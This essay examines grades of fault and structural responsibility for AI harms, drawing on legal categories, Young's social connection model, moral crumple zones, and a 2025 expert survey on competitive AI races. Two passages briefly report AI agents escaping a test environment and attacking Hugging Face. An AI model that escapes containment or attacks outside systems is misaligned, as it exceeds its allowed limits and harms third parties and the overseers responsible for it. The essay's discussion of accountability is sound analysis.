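Lawyers distinguish more grades of fault than "accident" and "misuse". A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five: intent, oblique intent, recklessness, negligence and accident. They differ mainly in what a person knew or should have known. Legal systems name and divide them differently, and recklessness and negligence usually also depend on whether the risk was reasonable. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a dying patient is neither reckless nor negligent just because the patient might die.

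Suppose a company releases a model that recommends drug doses to hospitals. It saves doctors a few minutes a day, a benefit far too small to justify killing anyone. On rare occasions it recommends ten times the right dose, and twenty patients die before the hospitals stop using it. Every row of the table has the same model, release date and number of deaths.

| Grade | The company's knowledge when it released the model | Did it want the deaths? |
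|---|---|---|
| Intent | It knew that patients would die | Yes |
| Oblique intent | It knew that patients would die | No, it wanted the revenue |
| Recklessness | Its tests had shown that patients might die | No |
| Negligence | It didn't know, because it had skipped a standard test that would have revealed the danger | No |
| Blameless accident | It didn't know, although it had run every test that a careful company would run | No |

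Knowledge alone can't turn the other grades into intent, which also requires a different aim. A company can be certain that patients will die and still not want them to. A negligent company knows no more than one that causes a blameless accident, but it would have known more if it had taken reasonable care.

If "accident" means any harm that the developer didn't want, it covers all unintentional harm, so most of the important differences in blame are between one accident and another. The term applies equally to harm caused by a company that saw the danger in its own test results and released the model anyway, and to harm caused by a company that did everything right.

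Krueger's post describes several of these grades without separating them. Developers who should have known better are negligent. Those who did know, and accepted a small chance of catastrophe for personal gain, are reckless. Causing a known side effect is oblique intent if the developer was certain of it. The developer who wouldn't spend 10 to spare society 100 in expected damage could also count as legally reckless, even though it calculated the odds carefully, because it knowingly imposed an unreasonable risk on other people.

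Even with these grades, it can be hard to decide which harm the company needed to foresee. Suppose it releases fifty models, each with a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw that testing would miss. The company can truthfully say of any one model that it expected no disaster. Yet the chance that at least one of the fifty is dangerous is about 64%, which the company could have calculated beforehand. Whether the eventual deaths were a blameless accident depends on whether we judge the release of one model or the decision to release fifty.

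A company could also try to lower its degree of fault by learning less. If it tests the model, finds the danger and goes ahead, it is reckless, but if it skips the test, it may be only negligent. Some courts deal with this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Without such a rule, punishing recklessness more severely than negligence gives companies a reason to avoid tests that might have unwelcome results.

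What a careful company should know also changes over time. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody expected hundreds of agents to leave a test environment together and attack another company. That argument has been much weaker since OpenAI, METR and others published their findings. If a developer has strengthened its controls since then and its agents escape again, it may still have taken reasonable care, but it can't claim the danger was unknown.

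Krueger's case against dividing harms into accidents and misuse is much stronger than his case against the word "accident". Many people blame companies for accidents, and there is little evidence that replacing the word would change this. But the division only shows whether anybody intended a harm. Most AI disasters will be unintended, and calling them accidents doesn't distinguish reckless developers from unlucky ones. Calling them "structural" doesn't either, and Shah worries that this term suggests even more strongly that nobody did wrong.

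To separate them, investigators need to know which tests the developer ran, what the results were, and who saw them and when. The NTSB's report on Elaine Herzberg's death uses the neutral word "collision" in its title, but it also describes how Uber staffed and supervised its test cars, which is much of what readers need to judge the company.

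## Who is responsible for a structural harm

Shah wrote in a comment on Krueger's post that the word "structural" worries him because he takes it to mean that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". A company could use this to excuse rushed testing, by blaming the market and claiming that its executives only did what anyone else would have done.

Krueger accepted this as a rhetorical argument against the word but kept using it, because he thinks it often describes reality better and draws attention to incentives. He expects that without the word, people will mistake a warning about AI for science fiction about a machine becoming conscious, or for an ordinary problem with unreliable software.

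Another commenter complained that the word "accident" leaves nobody culpable, and asked who, in that case, "killed the world". The same question applies to the word "structural". Incentives explain why many companies are tempted to rush, but a company that gives in can still be at fault. Players in the experimental race game behaved very differently under identical rules, so pressure seldom removes all choice.

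### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome when many people each contributed a little to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that modern organizations divide tasks among many people and machines, which makes it hard to connect one person's action with another person's injury.

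Suppose five teams check a new AI model one after another, and each normally catches half of the dangerous flaws that reach it. About 3.1% of flaws get past all five. With a launch approaching, every team shortens its checks and catches only 40%. If only one team had done this, the share of flaws missed would have risen to about 3.8%, but because all five did, it rises to 7.8%. Each team can truthfully say that its shortcut alone would have added only 0.6 percentage points. Five such increases add up to 3.1 points, but the actual increase is 4.7, so about a third of it comes from the way the shortcuts combine.

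A manager who knew that all five teams were cutting their checks could be responsible for the combination. The problem is worse when nobody is assigned to look at the whole process, as at Uber's self-driving unit, which had no dedicated safety manager. It is worse still if the teams belong to five competing companies, because only a government can give them all orders.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands among four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are "bugs", where developers shrug off errors as unavoidable; the "computer as scapegoat", where people blame the machine as if it were a moral actor; and "ownership without liability", where companies own the software but deny responsibility for what it does. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at six locations. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues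 (2022), including Nissenbaum, later applied all four barriers to machine learning.

A developer that can't prevent every error in an AI model can still decide where to sell it. One wrong answer in a thousand hardly matters for film recommendations, but it means 100 wrong doses in every 100,000 prescriptions. The excuse about bugs is still more tempting with AI, because a trained model makes errors that no programmer wrote.

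People can more easily shift blame to machines that act without step-by-step instructions. "AI agents attacked Hugging Face" is accurate, but it leaves out that OpenAI chose their task and built the environment that failed to contain them. The law can reduce ownership without liability by making developers pay for harm, though they can't pay more than they own.

### Blame for the nearest operator

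People often find someone to blame for a failure, but it may be the wrong person, or only one of several people responsible. The researcher Madeleine Elish found that when automated systems fail, blame often falls on the nearest human operator. She called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Uber's crash fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, since prosecutors charged the operator and not the company. The operator had broken a rule, so a person in that position can be at fault. But punishing her left out the people who had decided to put one operator in each car.

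NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* suggests that people blame individuals for structural harms because a disaster is easier to understand if one reckless person caused it than if it arose from many decisions and circumstances. Blaming one person also lets them go on believing that bad things happen because of rogue individuals.

An article on AIhub adds that operators also prevent most failures, and that the AI system gets the credit. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 100 dangerous recommendations a month and nurses catch 98 of them. A manager who counts only injured patients sees two failures and may conclude that the hospital needs fewer nurses. If the remaining nurses catch only half the errors, failures rise to 50 a month, and the nurse on duty is again the easiest person to blame.

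### Shared responsibility without blame

Sometimes a person is harmed although no one has broken a rule. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), the philosopher Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment because a developer has bought the building. Sandy works in a suburban mall, and the few apartments near it are too expensive. After two months she finds a small one 45 minutes away by car, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent. She has already spent her savings on a down payment for a car, so she may become homeless.

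Nobody in the story treats Sandy unusually badly. One rental agent goes out of his way to help her, and the deposit is a normal requirement. Young still calls her situation an injustice, because it is a predictable result of how people build, finance and rent out housing. The injustice is structural because it comes from the ordinary actions of many people, and no one can trace which of them caused which part.

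Young's main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is clothing made in sweatshops. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Young distinguishes two ways of assigning responsibility in such a system. Under the "liability model", we blame the people whose voluntary actions caused a harm, unless they have a good excuse. Under her "social connection model", everyone who contributes to an unjust process has a responsibility to help change it, including retailers and shoppers who have done nothing blameworthy.

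Responsibility based on social connection differs from liability in several ways. Under it, finding one person guilty doesn't clear everyone else. People also have to question practices they take for granted, such as retailers spending more on advertising than on the workers who make the clothes. The aim is to prevent future harm rather than punish past harm. Because no one can change the system alone, people can meet this shared responsibility only by acting together.

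Young still held that factory managers who hire thugs to beat workers are guilty of crimes, and that governments deserve blame when they fail to enforce labor laws. Her view offers an answer to Shah, because someone who calls a harm structural can still ask whether anyone did wrong, and can also ask who should now change the conditions.

She also had a practical reason for keeping the two questions apart. People who feel accused look for excuses or for someone else to blame, and both are easy to find when the harm is structural. An executive may stop listening if told that AI companies are reckless, but might help write a common rule if told that all of them need one.

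But a company could use talk of shared responsibility to avoid blame it deserves. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes a similar objection about politics, arguing that Young's model leads people to play down the guilt of the American public, which voted to continue the Iraq war when it re-elected George W. Bush.

This objection is especially serious for frontier AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas the clothing trade has thousands of firms between a shopper and a seamstress. Identifiable people at each AI company decide when to release its models, and investigators with access to the records could often find out who knew what. Blame should therefore play a larger part here than in Young's examples, even if competition put every company under the same pressure.

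### Four criteria applied to AI

People who share a responsibility need not all do the same thing. Gunnemyr's *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020) sets out the four criteria in Young's last book for deciding what each person should do: their power over the process, the privilege or benefit they get from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. The table applies these criteria to the race between AI developers.

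| | Power | Privilege | Interest in slowing the race | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | High over its own testing and releases, limited over rivals | High, from revenue and influence | Mixed, since it fears both a disaster and losing its lead | High, because there are few rivals, though competition law restricts agreements |
| **Chip supplier** | High, because developers need its chips | High, because it can sell to every competitor | Low, because a faster race sells more chips | Moderate, mainly through work with governments |
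| **Regulator** | High at home if the law gives it authority, low abroad | Low | High if it puts public safety first, lower if it wants its country to win | High at home, and dependent on treaties abroad |
| **User** | Low alone | Moderate, from better and cheaper products | High, because users may suffer the harm | Low until users organize |

A developer controls its own tests, so it can publish the results and let outsiders examine unreleased models. A chip supplier can record where its most advanced chips go, which would help inspectors verify an agreement. A regulator can require the same tests of every developer. A user can report failures, and a hospital or union that represents many users can refuse products whose makers don't publish safety tests.

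The criteria for assigning responsibility often conflict. The chip supplier has a lot of power to slow the race but gains from it, while users have a strong reason to slow it but little power. Young saw the same mismatch in sweatshops. She argued that the workers shared responsibility for changing their conditions because they had the strongest interest in change and knew the factories best, but that they often needed support from richer people elsewhere.

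Young does not say how to weigh the criteria against each other. She also, as Gunnemyr explains, leaves people some freedom in how they meet their responsibility. Parents should make sure their children learn to swim, for example, but can largely choose how and when. This freedom suits a user with little time, but it is too generous to a developer, which could sponsor a safety conference and claim to have done its share. Requiring more of developers would take specific duties, and probably a law.

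Gunnemyr's main objection to Young's view is that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. He imagines a group that has nothing to do with child prostitution but could greatly reduce it. Young's view implies that the group has no responsibility to do so, which is hard to believe. Similarly, a government without an AI industry might be well placed to host talks between the United States and China, and that seems a good enough reason to ask it to.

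Gunnemyr also argues that some participants have an excuse or more pressing obligations. A clerk who has to use a chatbot at work contributes to the developer's revenue, but it would be unreasonable to expect much from the clerk. Gunnemyr suggests that participation seems to matter because most participants also cause the harm, benefit from it, have ties to the victims or can help. These more basic reasons would still apply especially to frontier developers, who cause more of the danger and earn more from it than almost anyone else.

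In *Structural Responsibility* (2024), Marin agrees that people have different responsibilities but disputes that benefit and power justify the differences. Marin argues that unjust structures shape the people within them, and that this gives those people the power to transform the structures.

### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Companies under competitive pressure often defend themselves by saying they have little choice. Young reports that factory owners say they can't pay for better ventilation or time off because competitors would undercut them. Some AI developers go further and argue that their absence would make things worse, because a less careful company would take their place. Their argument combines a factual claim about what would happen without them with a moral claim that they may therefore go ahead.

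To test the factual claim with invented numbers, suppose Developer A is deciding whether to compete with Developer B. If A stays out, B will release a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A's system would have a 4% chance. If A competes, each developer is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner releases a system.

| | Risk if A wins | Risk if B wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
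| A stays out | | 10% | 10% |
| A competes, and B keeps to its schedule | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| A competes, and B hurries a little | 4% | 14% | 9% |
| A competes, and B hurries a lot | 4% | 18% | 11% |

A is more careful than B in every row, but it makes the world safer only if B's risk stays below 16%. If both companies release their systems and the risks are independent, the total risk is 13.6% even when B doesn't hurry. For the defense to hold, B must be careless, and A must also replace B's system or make it safer without speeding B up too much. A is a poor judge of whether it meets these conditions, because it profits from believing that it should compete.

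A company may still be responsible for releasing a dangerous system even if a rival would have released it anyway. Suppose ten companies are each ready to release the same system. Each can truthfully say that if it held back, another would go ahead. If this excused one company, it would excuse all ten, and nobody would be responsible for a disaster that all of them were willing to cause. The excuse also covers only what competition forces a company to do. A factory owner may be unable to raise wages alone, but competitors don't force him to have workers beaten. Similarly, a rival's launch might explain why a company shortened a test, but not why it hid the results.

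The defense is strongest when the developer claims to reduce danger and doesn't argue that the system is inevitable. In the second row of the table, A lowers the risk from 10% to 7%. If A knew this and stayed out to avoid complicity, it would leave everyone else in more danger. A careful developer might also discover safety methods that others copy, or show regulators that a strict test is practical. Under these conditions, it could be right to build the system.

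A developer that relies on this argument should still disclose its test results and its evidence about rivals, because outsiders can't check the argument without them. It should also support binding rules for all developers. Young notes that governments usually justify labor standards by arguing that decent employers then need not fear that less scrupulous ones will undersell them. A developer that lobbies against such rules helps preserve the careless competition it cites as an excuse.

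A developer that justifies its work by saying it takes the place of a careless rival must also be ready to stop if the others do, because the argument fails once there is no such rival. It could make this commitment credible by stating in advance which companies would have to stop and what evidence of that it would accept. Anthropic has met some of these obligations by admitting outside evaluators and outlining legislation, but its 2026 policy revision made its restraint depend more on what its competitors do.

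People disagree about how realistic a joint stop would be. Krueger thinks it would be much easier to coordinate around never building artificial general intelligence than around waiting until someone can build it safely. In the same discussion, Byrnes thought it might be feasible to delay the technology for a while, but not forever. If Byrnes is right, a promise to stop would still matter, because researchers could use the extra time for safety work.

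### What 272 experts judged

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts how dangerous competition is and who should deal with it. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

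The experts rated 24 risks, each judging only those they knew about. For every risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Competitive dynamics received an average severity of 3.49, about halfway between "substantial" and "severe". This was the highest score, tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

On average, the experts estimate a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics will cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments continue as they are. The 95% confidence interval, 12.0% to 21.6%, describes uncertainty about the average opinion of such experts, so the true risk could easily lie outside it.

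Catastrophes in this study included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and damage to civilization such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. At Jones's figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk of death, a million lives are worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A market crash like the one among the twenty banks could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone, so the 16.6% isn't a forecast of mass death.

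The experts thought that pragmatic, cost-effective measures would lower the figure for competitive dynamics to 7%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under current practices | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics has the largest proportional fall of these four risks. The study warns that higher risks have more room to fall, but this can't be the whole explanation, because power centralization started higher and fell less. The experts may consider competition relatively easy to restrain. However, the study didn't specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined voluntary standards and another a strict law.

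These probabilities are opinions and may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a proven record as forecasters, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of the participants were from Europe or North America. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices.

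The experts also judged users and the affected public most vulnerable to the risks, and held developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with them. The study warns that competition could weaken both responsible groups at once. It also warns of an "accountability sink", in which so many people share a responsibility that nobody takes it on.

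One expert argued that giving responsibility to affected people would misplace accountability, because they lack the power to reduce the risk. Young would agree that they shouldn't take the blame, but she would still ask them to organize. The disagreement is partly about what "responsible" means. The study's single score combined whether someone ought to act, whether they are able to, and how much they contribute to the harm.

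This makes the result for infrastructure providers hard to interpret. The experts assigned these companies, which supply computing power or data, comparatively little responsibility, although a chip supplier scores high on Young's criteria of power and privilege. They may have thought that such companies can do little, or that they can do a lot but have no duty to. The category also combined computing and data suppliers, which have different ways of influencing a race.
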